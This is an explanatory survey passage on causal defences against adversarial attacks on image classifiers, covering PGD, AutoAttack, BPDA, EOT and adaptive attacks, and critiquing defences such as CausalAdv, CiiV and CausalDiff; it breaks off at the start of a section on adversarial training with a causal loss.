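# Causal defences against adversarial attacks on deep networks, and how they fare against adaptive attackers

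## Adversarial examples, adaptive attacks and the causal terms used

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker might shift the colour values in a picture of a ship by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly then labels the altered picture "truck". Attacks like this almost always succeed against deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most image recognition, unless the designers have taken precautions.

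A network trained to label photographs learns whatever correlates with a label such as "ship", including features that have nothing to do with whether the object is a ship. Causal defences are based on the idea that attackers use these features, and that a network relying only on causes would give them much less to exploit. Judging this idea requires some knowledge of how attacks work, because robustness is easy to mismeasure, and the errors nearly always make the defence look stronger than it is.

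### What counts as an attack

Take a classifier f, an input x with correct label y, and a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets further from y. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If the resulting δ changes the predicted class, x + δ is an adversarial example. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change.

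Two norms dominate, and the CIFAR-10 dataset shows how they differ. Its images are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. Its usual budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker move every value up or down by as much as eight brightness levels out of 256. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its usual budget is 0.5. An attacker could use all of that to move one value halfway across its range, or to move every value equally by a little over two levels. An l-infinity attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 produces an l2 distance of about 1.74, so the two budgets are not interchangeable.

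Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, ideally under every allowed perturbation. Computing that exactly is intractable in general, so *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark and leaderboard, runs strong attacks and counts the inputs that are still classified correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because the attacks may miss adversarial examples that exist. Certified robustness, a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the prediction, gives a lower bound, which is often far below the true figure.

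A robustness figure also depends on who is attacking. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state a threat model for every defence, specifying what the attacker wants (any error, or one particular wrong class), what changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that security must not depend on keeping the method secret, so a white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. Fresh random numbers at each prediction meet this condition, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, since an attacker could work it out by subtraction. An attack that makes changes outside the stated limits may be informative, but it does not count as breaking the defence.

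### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. One l-infinity step is

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Proj pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. Suppose one value starts at brightness level 100, with a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, and a random starting point puts it at 103. If the gradient is positive the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which Proj cuts back to 108. If the sign flips later, it comes down to 106. All the values move like this at once, for anywhere from seven steps to thousands. A single step that spends the whole budget in one go is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

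Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main argument for trusting PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attacker who uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. The conjecture assumes that the gradients are usable and that the attacker sets up the search sensibly, but both assumptions fail quite often.

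Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to PGD's fixed step size and to its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD stalls. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single decision. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that nobody tunes:

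1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. The step size starts at twice the budget and halves whenever progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far.
2. Auto-PGD on a loss called the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes. This loss divides the gap between the true class's score and the target's by the spread among the top scores, so rescaling the scores has no effect.
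3. FAB (fast adaptive boundary), also aimed at nine classes, which searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses into another class.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries per picture.

An image counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail. The variety of attacks matters. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under the full set. Across 49 published models without randomness, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. AutoAttack is still a common choice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, uses it because its settings are fixed and its attacks are diverse. Croce and Hein recommend it as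 a minimum test for new defences.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the defence to beat. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the result. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of pictures against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed pictures instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in training.

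For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples made with seven PGD steps of two pixel levels each, within a budget of eight levels. The network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly and 45.8% under a twenty-step white-box attack. An ordinarily trained network of the same design reached 95.2% on clean pictures, so the gain in robustness came with a loss of 7.9 percentage points in clean accuracy. Networks trained on single-step examples at the same budget showed no robustness to PGD, so the attack used in training also has to be a good one.

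Many later defences add something to adversarial training, so the useful measure is how much robustness the addition contributes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

### Gradient masking, BPDA and EOT

Some defences stop PGD without removing any adversarial examples. The attack gets poor gradients and fails to find the examples that remain within the perturbation budget. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence's design can cause it. The defence may contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that any one gradient is mostly noise. Or it may pass the input through a long loop of computation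 in which gradients vanish or explode. They found masking in seven of the nine defences they examined from a single conference.

For steps without a useful derivative they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Suppose the defence first cleans the picture with a function g and then classifies it, so the whole system is f(g(x)). If the cleaning works as intended, g(x) is close to x, so the attacker can pretend that g has the derivative of a function that does nothing:

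∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The attacker runs the real g in the forward pass and uses the substitute only to compute gradients in the backward pass. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors mostly cancel out. Using the substitute in both passes works far worse, and failed completely against one defence. If g does more than lightly clean the input, the attacker can replace the identity function with any differentiable function that approximates g.

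Against randomness the tool is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Write f(x; r) for the classifier's output when its random draw is r. The attacker averages gradients over n independent draws:

∇E[f(x; r)] = E[∇f(x; r)] ≈ (1/n) · ( ∇f(x; r₁) + … + ∇f(x; rₙ) )

The attacker only needs to know the distribution of the defender's random draws, not which draw comes next. Averaging over n draws takes n times the computation, and the average is still noisy when n is small. Croce and Hein use 20 draws per step when they test randomised defences. An evaluation that runs PGD against a random defence without averaging provides very little evidence about its robustness.

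### What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. EOT and BPDA are tools, and using one does not by itself make an attack adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen published defences they examined, although almost all of these came with an evaluation their designers described as adaptive. A common fault in those evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how it should change for the new one.

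Tramèr and colleagues work mostly by reading each defence's paper and code closely. They guess which component the defence depends on and write a loss that targets it. The loss must be consistent, meaning that a higher value always brings the attacker nearer to success. Otherwise, even a perfect optimiser can fail to find an adversarial example. They then try the attack, see how it fails, and revise it. The resulting attacks tended to be simpler than the ones in the original papers. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the process. AutoAttack is automatic, so a good AutoAttack score cannot replace an adaptive test.

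Not everyone uses "adaptive" this way. In a reply included in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), the designers of a defence called Sabre explain that they took the word to mean picking the most effective existing attack for each input, and that they left attacks built specifically against Sabre for future work. When writers say they "evaluated against adaptive attacks", it is worth checking which meaning they intend.

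Short of designing a new attack, a reader can look for warning signs. Athalye and colleagues list several:

- Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones, since they search harder with the same information.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model.
- Attacks with no budget limit should bring accuracy to zero, because such an attacker could replace the picture with a different one altogether.
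- A larger budget should help the attacker, and random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradients miss.

The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues behaves as expected. Its accuracy falls from 56.1% under a single attack step to 50.0% under seven and 45.8% under twenty, and it is 64.2% on PGD examples made on a separately trained copy. By contrast, Croce and colleagues describe a defence on which Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy by more than ten points beyond the gradient attacks. The designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and thirty restarts of Square Attack lowered that to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack outperforms the gradient attacks in this way.

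A failed check shows that the attack is faulty, because a working attack could not produce that result. Passing every check does not prove that the defence is robust. It shows only that one attack beat another, or that the attack works with an unrealistically large budget. A different attack might still do better at the budget that matters, and Athalye and colleagues say that their list may not cover every case of masking.

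Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) built a stricter check in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They keep the defended network's feature layers and retrain its last layer so that each test picture is guaranteed to have at least one adversarial example within the budget. Then they run the defence's original attack to see whether it finds one. Eleven of thirteen flawed evaluations failed this check. One of the two that passed used a sound attack against the label the network predicted instead of the true label, so the attack sometimes corrected the network's mistakes, which a test of the attack alone could not reveal. The other passed because the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing usually succeeded. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that their test may be hard or impossible to build for classifiers that compare likelihoods under generative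 models, as some causal defences do.

### The current yardstick

The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 gives a sense of what a good number is. These are l-infinity figures at a budget of 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, a variant with a different loss (2019; budget 0.031) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
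| Leading entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading model on the RobustBench list is a very large adversarially trained network that used 300 million synthetic images as extra training data. No entry on the list is newer than 2024. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. MeanSparse would be first with its 75.28% under AutoAttack, but it is second because its accuracy falls to 73.10% under Auto-PGD with BPDA. For the l2 norm, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 84.86% at 128/255 (about 0.5).

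The leaderboard excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero, classifiers with any randomness at prediction time, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop before answering. Croce and colleagues exclude randomness because EOT often works but sometimes falls short, and because a model whose answer varies from run to run does not have a robust accuracy in the same sense. They acknowledge that randomness can help and that some proofs of robustness depend on it, and they say they will lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test for such models becomes available. Under these rules, a causal defence that masks parts of the image at random gets no official entry, so readers have to rely on tests run by its designers or their critics.

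### Causes, correlations and a picture of a ship

Most of the causal terms come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but an important one comes from econometrics. A made-up collection of photographs is enough to explain them.

Half the pictures come from a harbour and half from a motorway, and people label each one "ship" or "truck" by the vehicle they see. At the harbour, 80% of the pictures show ships and 90% have water in the background. On the motorway, 10% show ships (boats on trailers) and 10% have a lake in the background. Within each place, vehicle and background vary independently.

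A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Here the place affects the vehicle, the place affects the background, and the vehicle affects the tag. Add a rule for how each variable follows from its direct causes, and the graph becomes a structural causal model. The vehicle is a causal factor for the tag. The background is a non-causal one, since no arrow leads from it to the tag. (Papers often say "content" and "style" for the same distinction.)

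The background still predicts the tag rather well. Of the pictures with water, 90% come from the harbour, so the share tagged "ship" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. Without water it is 17%. Someone who guessed from the background alone would be right 78% of the time, so training on these pictures encourages a network to rely partly on the background. The place is a confounder because it causes both background and tag, which makes them correlate although neither affects the other.

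Now suppose an editor paints water behind every vehicle, wherever the picture came from. This is an intervention, written do, and it cuts the background off from its usual cause. The share tagged "ship" is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%, and it would be the same 45% if the editor had painted dry land. In symbols, with Y for the tag, B for the background and C for the place:

P(Y | B) = Σ P(Y | B, C) · P(C | B)

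P(Y | do(B)) = Σ P(Y | B, C) · P(C)

Both sums run over the places and differ only in their weights, because seeing water is evidence about where the photographer stood, while painting it in is not.

The second formula requires a record of the place. If nobody kept one, an instrumental variable can sometimes be used instead. Suppose the camera app tosses a coin for each picture and on heads tints some backgrounds to look like water, so that 80% of the pictures appear to have water on heads and 50% on tails. The coin has no connection with the place, and it can affect the tag only through the background. If people write "ship" 45% of the time on both heads and tails, the estimated effect of the background is the change in tags divided by the change in backgrounds, 0/30, or zero. This is correct, and finding it required no knowledge of the place. But the method assumes that the coin has no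 other way to affect the tag. If the tint also hid small boats on trailers, the estimate would be wrong, and the error might not be detectable from the data.

Interventions describe what happens across a population, while a counterfactual concerns a single case. For a photograph of a white truck at dusk with dry land behind it, one counterfactual question is what the tag would have been if there had been water behind the truck. To answer it, one infers the details particular to the picture (this truck, this light, this angle), changes the background, and runs the causal model with everything else held fixed. The tag is still "truck", so if a trained network's answer switches to "ship" on the repainted picture, the network has been using the background.

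Papers on causal defences differ in which way they draw the arrow between picture and label. Some treat Y as a label that somebody assigns after looking at the whole picture X, so the arrow runs from X to Y and it makes sense to estimate P(Y | do(X)). Others treat Y as the vehicle in front of the camera, which produces the picture, so the arrow runs from Y to X. Editing the picture does not change the vehicle, so in this case P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y) and is no use for classification. A classifier can instead compare how probable the picture would be if the vehicle were a ship with how probable it would be if the vehicle were a truck. Generative classifiers do this by modelling how each class produces pictures and choosing the class that best explains the input.

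## The theoretical case that causal features resist attack

Designers of causal defences often start from an experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) that did not use causal ideas. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argued that attackers exploit real patterns in the data. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or accidents of the training sample.

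### Features that predict the label and break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the budget:

useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

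robustly useful: E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can alter it to cause a misclassification. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favour robust features over non-robust ones.

To show that fragile features are predictive, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training picture and perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the picture as the target class, so a picture of a ship might be labelled "frog". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing.

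In a harder version, they chose the target by a fixed rule, so that every ship became, say, a frog. The visible object now consistently indicated the wrong label, and a network that learned from it would have failed on nearly every test picture. Accuracy was still 43.7%. Gabriel Goh pointed out in a response that a little of the 63.3% could come from traces of robust features in the perturbations. The harder version addresses this concern because robust features could only lower its accuracy.

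They also built a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network responds to. Ordinary training on this set, without any attacks, produced a network with good robust accuracy. When they used an ordinary network to select the features instead, the resulting network had almost no robust accuracy. So vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

The experiments make it hard to dismiss non-robust features as noise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, concludes that these features are useful for predicting labels even though people cannot recognise them. But the experiments don't prove that every adversarial example depends on such features, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025)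 offers one of the newer rival explanations. Superposition is the idea that a network packs more features into its layers than it has dimensions to keep them apart.

The causal reading adds the premise that the fragile features are those that correlate with the label without causing it. In *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021) argue that the theory needs a premise like this, because it is circular to explain adversarial examples by non-robust features if adversarial examples are how we identify those features. They propose that non-robust features are confounding effects. For instance, vertical edges often occur with the digit 1, so a network may count edges instead of learning the digit's shape, and an attacker can add edges more easily than redraw the digit.

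*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that features that are causal parents of the target remain predictive under interventions, while non-causal shortcuts do not. For the collection of ships and trucks, this clearly holds for some interventions. Painting water behind a truck, for example, does not affect a classifier that relies only on the vehicle. But an l-infinity attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image, including those that depict the vehicle. The paper also cites a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt that agents robust across environments must have learned a causal model of the world. A defence needs the converse, that learning a causal model leads to robustness.

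The relabelling experiment measures only correlation, so it cannot settle whether the premise is true. Counterexamples are also easy to find in both directions. The average blueness of the lower half of a picture is a non-causal feature, because it is evidence of water, and the presence of water does not make an object a ship. This feature is still robust, because a budget of 8/255 can shift the average by only about 3% of its range. The faint lines of a ship's rigging are a causal feature, because they are part of the ship, but a change of eight brightness levels may be enough to erase them.

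### Four causal graphs

Four defences show how differently people have turned the premise into a graph.

*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) introduces a generative classifier called deep CAMA. Its graph gives the picture X three kinds of cause: the label Y, causes Z that cannot be manipulated (such as a person's writing style), and causes M that can (such as a rotation or a shift). The paper defines a valid attack as an intervention on M. Such an attack doesn't change the mechanism that turns causes into pictures, so a classifier that has learned this mechanism can search for the label that best accounts for the picture, allowing for some manipulation.

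This definition leaves out most of the attacks behind published robustness figures. PGD computes its perturbation from the true label and the victim's weights, so M would depend on Y. In the deep CAMA paper, Zhang and colleagues write that FGSM and PGD are "not guaranteed to be valid attacks", since a manipulation that depends on the label might change the true class. They also say their design excludes gradient-based attacks that depend on the victim model, and they leave those attacks to future work. They did test deep CAMA against PGD, but no prediction for that test follows from their causal argument.

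*CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) adds the white-box attacker to the causal graph. Content and style are independent and together produce the natural image, while content alone produces the label. A separate variable E, the perturbation, depends on the image, the label and the network's weights. E is zero for ordinary data and chosen by PGD for adversarial data. The attacker cannot change the style, because a new texture or background would be visible.

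According to CausalAdv, style can mislead a classifier even if it is independent of content, because the two become correlated once the picture is known. Suppose half of all pictures show ships and half, independently, have bluish light, and a blue band appears whenever either is present. Two thirds of the pictures with the band show ships. Among those with bluish light, the share is one half, and among those without it, every picture shows a ship. So style carries information about the label, given the picture, although neither affects the other.

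From this, CausalAdv's designers conclude that vulnerability originates in networks' reliance on the correlation between style and label. They write the prediction as a sum over styles s:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s)

They argue that an imperceptible attack hardly changes the style, so the damage must come through the second factor. But that conclusion is too specific to follow from the algebra, because the same identity holds for any variable. Summing over contents c instead gives Σ P(c | X) · P(Y | X, c). If content fixes the label, the second factor cannot change, so all the damage must come through the first, which is the reading of content from the picture. The correlation is also not a mistake, because anyone who knows that the light was bluish should be less sure that the blue band is a ship.

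Tang and colleagues call their defence CiiV, for causal intervention by instrumental variable. Its graph has a common cause: an unseen confounder, such as a local texture or a faint shadow, affects both the picture and the label, and the picture also affects the label directly. They describe an attack aimed at class t as

maximise over δ: P(Y = t | X = x + δ) − P(Y = t | do(X = x + δ))

subject to P(Y = t | do(X = x + δ)) = P(Y = t | do(X = x))

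The attacker may change the picture within the budget as long as the picture's causal effect on the label stays the same, so they can exploit only the confounding. Masks over the picture serve as the instrumental variable.

*CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a graph close to CausalAdv's. Label-causing factors, such as the eyes, ears and nose of a horse, produce both the picture and the label. The remaining factors, such as fur colour and background, produce only the picture. The attacker may use any method and may know the whole defence. The perturbation is meant to change the model's estimate of the remaining factors but not its estimate of the label-causing ones.

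| Defence | Arrows | What the attacker may change | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CAMA | Label, fixed causes and manipulable causes → picture | The manipulable causes, without consulting the label or the victim network | Causes go on producing pictures in the same way |
| CausalAdv | Content and style → picture; content → label | A perturbation that may depend on picture, label and weights | Content and style are independent |
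| CiiV | Confounder → picture and label; picture → label; mask → picture | The picture, if its causal effect on the label stays the same | The mask affects the label only through causal features |
| CausalDiff | Label-causing factors → picture and label; other factors → picture | The picture, with knowledge of the whole defence | A model can separate the two groups of factors |

These graphs differ on where the harmful correlation comes from. In the collection of ships and trucks, the place causes both the vehicle and the background, and someone who saw only the background could guess the tag correctly 78% of the time. CiiV's graph has a similar common cause. In the CausalAdv and CausalDiff graphs, the background would be independent of the vehicle, so seeing it alone would not help anyone guess the tag. The Deep CAMA paper includes graphs in which the label and the manipulable causes share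 a cause, but its model treats the two as independent.

### Inferring a cause from its effect

In three of the four graphs, no arrow leads from the picture to the label. This affects the general argument about causal parents, because if the vehicle produces the pixels, no pixel is a causal parent of the vehicle. "Causal feature" must then mean a hidden factor upstream of the picture, which a classifier can only infer.

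Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, use "anticausal prediction" to mean predicting a cause from its effect. Their example is a handwritten digit. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention causes a hand movement that produces an image. A classifier that labels the image "7" is inferring the cause from the effect. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, say that most machine-learning tasks are anticausal.

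The direction matters because of an assumption that Schölkopf and colleagues make about nature: the mechanism that turns causes into effects contains no information about how common each cause is. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change with it. Suppose a certain silhouette appears in 80% of pictures of ships and 20% of pictures of trucks. When half the vehicles are ships, a picture with the silhouette shows a ship 80% of the time. If ships become rarer and make up only a tenth, the figure is

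0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

Ships and trucks look the same as before, so P(X | Y) has not changed, but P(Y | X) has. A network trained to output P(Y | X) directly is now badly calibrated. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling P(X | Y) and inverting it with Bayes' rule, so that the new class frequencies can replace the old ones. Kilbertus and colleagues go further and propose using the network that outputs P(Y | X) only to suggest labels, then checking each suggestion against a causal model.

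This is a good argument for generative classifiers when class frequencies shift, which is the kind of problem Schölkopf and colleagues had in mind. They do not discuss attacks. An attack changes what pictures of ships look like without changing the number of ships, so it changes P(X | Y), which the argument holds fixed. Deep CAMA addresses this by adding manipulations to the mechanism, but this excludes manipulations that depend on the victim model.

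### A hundred weak features

The central claim, that causal features resist attack, can be checked with arithmetic, using one set of numbers in a simple model. The model comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which used it to show that accuracy and robustness can conflict.

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. A hundred weak features each have mean 0.2y and independent noise with standard deviation 1. Each feature alone predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but their sum has mean 20y and standard deviation 10. That mean is two standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.4 can shift every feature by 0.4 against the label. Each mean then becomes −0.2y, the sum has mean −20y, and accuracy falls to 2.3%.

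There is also one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The same shift moves a value of 1 to 0.6, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

The best classifier for unattacked data combines all 101 features and is right 99.2% of the time. If the attacker shifts only the weak features, its accuracy drops to about 10%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, with these probabilities, any classifier that reaches 99% on clean data has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. They also prove that, in a version with somewhat stronger weak features, a linear classifier trained on adversarial examples reaches 95% on both clean and attacked data, the same accuracy as the strong feature alone.

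The example so far does not depend on which features cause the label. Suppose that all hundred weak features are causes and the strong one is only a correlate, such as a watermark that one photographer puts on most pictures of ships. The numbers stay the same. A designer who followed the causal advice would remove the watermark and keep the causes, and so discard the only feature that survives the attack.

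The strong feature survives because its two values are 2 apart, which is large relative to the attacker's budget of 0.4. A weak feature's two class means are only 0.4 apart, so the attacker can swap them.

Changing the norm reverses the result. An attacker with an l2 budget of 1.1 can apply all of it to the strong feature, pushing it past zero and reducing its accuracy to 0%. If the attacker spreads the same budget evenly over the hundred weak features, each moves by only 0.11, and their sum is still right 82% of the time. The causal relations are the same under both norms, and only the way the attack's size is measured differs.

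Ilyas and colleagues prove something similar for two classes with bell-shaped distributions. The extra loss from an attack depends on the mismatch between the attacker's way of measuring distance and the natural spread of the data. When total variance is fixed, it is smallest if the data vary equally in every direction. In a direction with variance σ², the extra loss is

( Cσ² / (Cσ² − 1) )² − 1

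where C is the penalty on large perturbations. With C = 2 and variances of 2 and 2 in two directions, the total is about 1.6. With variances of 3 and 1 it is about 3.4, nearly all from the narrower direction. Causes do not appear in the formula.

Defenders have two replies. The first is that changing a real cause also changes the label. If the attacker alters the hundred causes before anyone assigns a label, the new labels will follow the altered features, and the classifier will still be right 97.7% of the time. That is correct, but in an ordinary attack the label is settled first. The attacker changes only the pixels in a picture of a ship, so the right label is still "ship". Measured against labels settled before the attack, the classifier's accuracy is 2.3%.

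A better argument for causal features is that, in photographs, they happen to be large. CausalAdv argues that an attacker who changed what matters for the task would also change people's judgements. Tang and colleagues assume that causal features are global structures and that adversarial patterns are local and fragile. This is plausible for a feature like the outline of a ship. But the protection then comes from the features' size, which can be measured without a causal graph, and adversarial training already pushes networks towards features that are large relative to the attacker's perturbation budget. A causal method would add something only if it found such features more reliably or more efficiently, or found ones that also withstand attacks not used in training.

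### Reading the causal factor from pixels

Suppose the factors that cause the label are large and well separated, and that an attack on the pixels leaves them unchanged. A classifier still has no direct access to them. A network g estimates them from the attacked picture x + δ, and a final step h turns that estimate into the prediction h(g(x + δ)). The attack may change the estimate greatly even if the true factors stay the same, so an attacker who could fool the original classifier can now try to fool g.

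In CausalAdv, the estimates of content and style are both linear functions of one learned representation, so a perturbation that shifts the representation can shift both. In CausalDiff, a large conventional image network makes the first estimate of the label-causing factors. CausalDiff measured the effect of attacks on synthetic data with known factors. On a scale where 0 means no change in direction, attacks moved the estimate by 0.27, compared with 0.29 in a version that did not separate the factors.

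CausalDiff first cleans the picture with a generative model, then adjusts its initial estimates of the factors until they reproduce the cleaned picture well. A perturbation that fools the image network might not survive this check. CausalDiff also reports that its white-box attacks send gradients through the entire procedure. This is a serious answer, but the cleaning and adjusting are themselves computations on attacked pixels, and long loops of computation are a well-known cause of gradient masking. The answer can succeed only if the attacks were strong enough, and we cannot determine that from theory.

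General "no free lunch" theorems limit how robust classifiers trained on clean data can be against attacks. The Deep CAMA paper argues that these theorems do not necessarily apply to its model, which can keep learning at test time from the manipulated pictures it receives. That may be so, but an adaptive attacker knows the update rule and can simulate it when choosing a perturbation. CausalAdv avoids the problem in a more familiar way, by training its estimates on adversarial examples, so some of its robustness must come from adversarial training. The CausalAdv paper notes that without the style term, one version of the method is identical to that of Mądry and colleagues.

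### Whether data can reveal the factors

A separate difficulty arises before any attacker appears. Designers draw hidden factors in a graph and train a model to find them, but different sets of factors can produce exactly the same pictures. Let s describe the vehicle and z the lighting, and suppose both are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Now define

s′ = (s + z) / √2 and z′ = (s − z) / √2

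These are also independent and standard normal, and a suitably adjusted generator produces the same pictures from them. Even with unlimited pictures, no one could tell which pair was the real one without other information. In statistical terms, the factors are not identifiable.

Labels help, because s predicts the tag better than the mixture s′ does. But they do not distinguish a cause from a good correlate, and the assumption of independence can encourage a model to combine the two. In the example of ships and trucks, vehicle and background are correlated because both depend on the place. CausalDiff's training penalises any dependence between the label-causing factors and the rest, so a model that stored the vehicle in the first group and the background in the second would incur a penalty. It could reduce the penalty by storing the water with the ship, which would also help it predict the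 tags. The supposedly causal factor would then contain the shortcut. How much this happens in practice depends on the penalty's weight.

In CausalDiff, Zhang and colleagues respond to worries about identifiability by citing a 2021 theorem by Liu and colleagues, which they say guarantees it for such graphs "under mild conditions". Such a guarantee concerns what one could learn about natural images from ideal data, and does not limit how far a particular trained network's estimate moves when somebody perturbs the input. Tang and colleagues concede that separating the factors is an open problem, and say they chose an instrument for this reason, since it does not require observing the confounder. They must still assume that their masks affect the label only through causal features.

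The causal graph is also hard to learn from data. Schölkopf and colleagues note that with just two variables, data cannot show which causes the other without further assumptions. In the CausalAdv paper, Zhang and colleagues say they based their graph on human knowledge because learning one from data as complex as images is too hard. That is a legitimate choice, but it means that good benchmark scores are weak evidence for the graph, since the same training procedure might work for reasons unrelated to it.

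### What a permitted perturbation may change

CiiV's argument depends on the constraint that perturbations leave P(Y | do(X)) unchanged, meaning that a person would give the altered picture the same tag as the original. Tang and colleagues assume this because perturbations are meant to be imperceptible, but they do not prove it for any particular budget. They call anything that changes the meaning of the picture "poisoning" and exclude it from their scope. The assumption is reasonable for most colour photographs at 8/255, but less safe for larger budgets or for pictures whose class depends on a faint detail.

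The conclusion follows almost by definition once the constraint is in place. Tang and colleagues define the confounding effect as the difference between P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)). If P(Y | do(X)) cannot change, then any change in P(Y | X) is a change in confounding, whatever produced it. But attackers work on a network's output, which only approximates P(Y | X). On a perturbed picture unlike anything in the training data, the network has to extrapolate, and it might do so badly even when no common cause of picture and label is involved. Under the definition, that error would also count as confounding. Tang and colleagues accused Ilyas and colleagues of circular reasoning, but their own definition has a similar weakness.

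Their main reply is to narrow the claim. They say that CiiV deals only with local, fragile confounders and does not try to remove meaningful ones, such as the keyboard that usually appears next to a monitor. They consider this enough because an attacker is not allowed to create or erase a keyboard. This is fair, but it also supports the lesson of the hundred features. The keyboard is non-causal and a network may well rely on it, but it is too big for an attacker to change within the budget.

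## Adversarial training with a causal objective

If causal features resist attack mainly because they are large, a cautious way to use them is to keep adversarial training and add a term to its loss that favours them:

loss = adversarial training loss + λ · causal term

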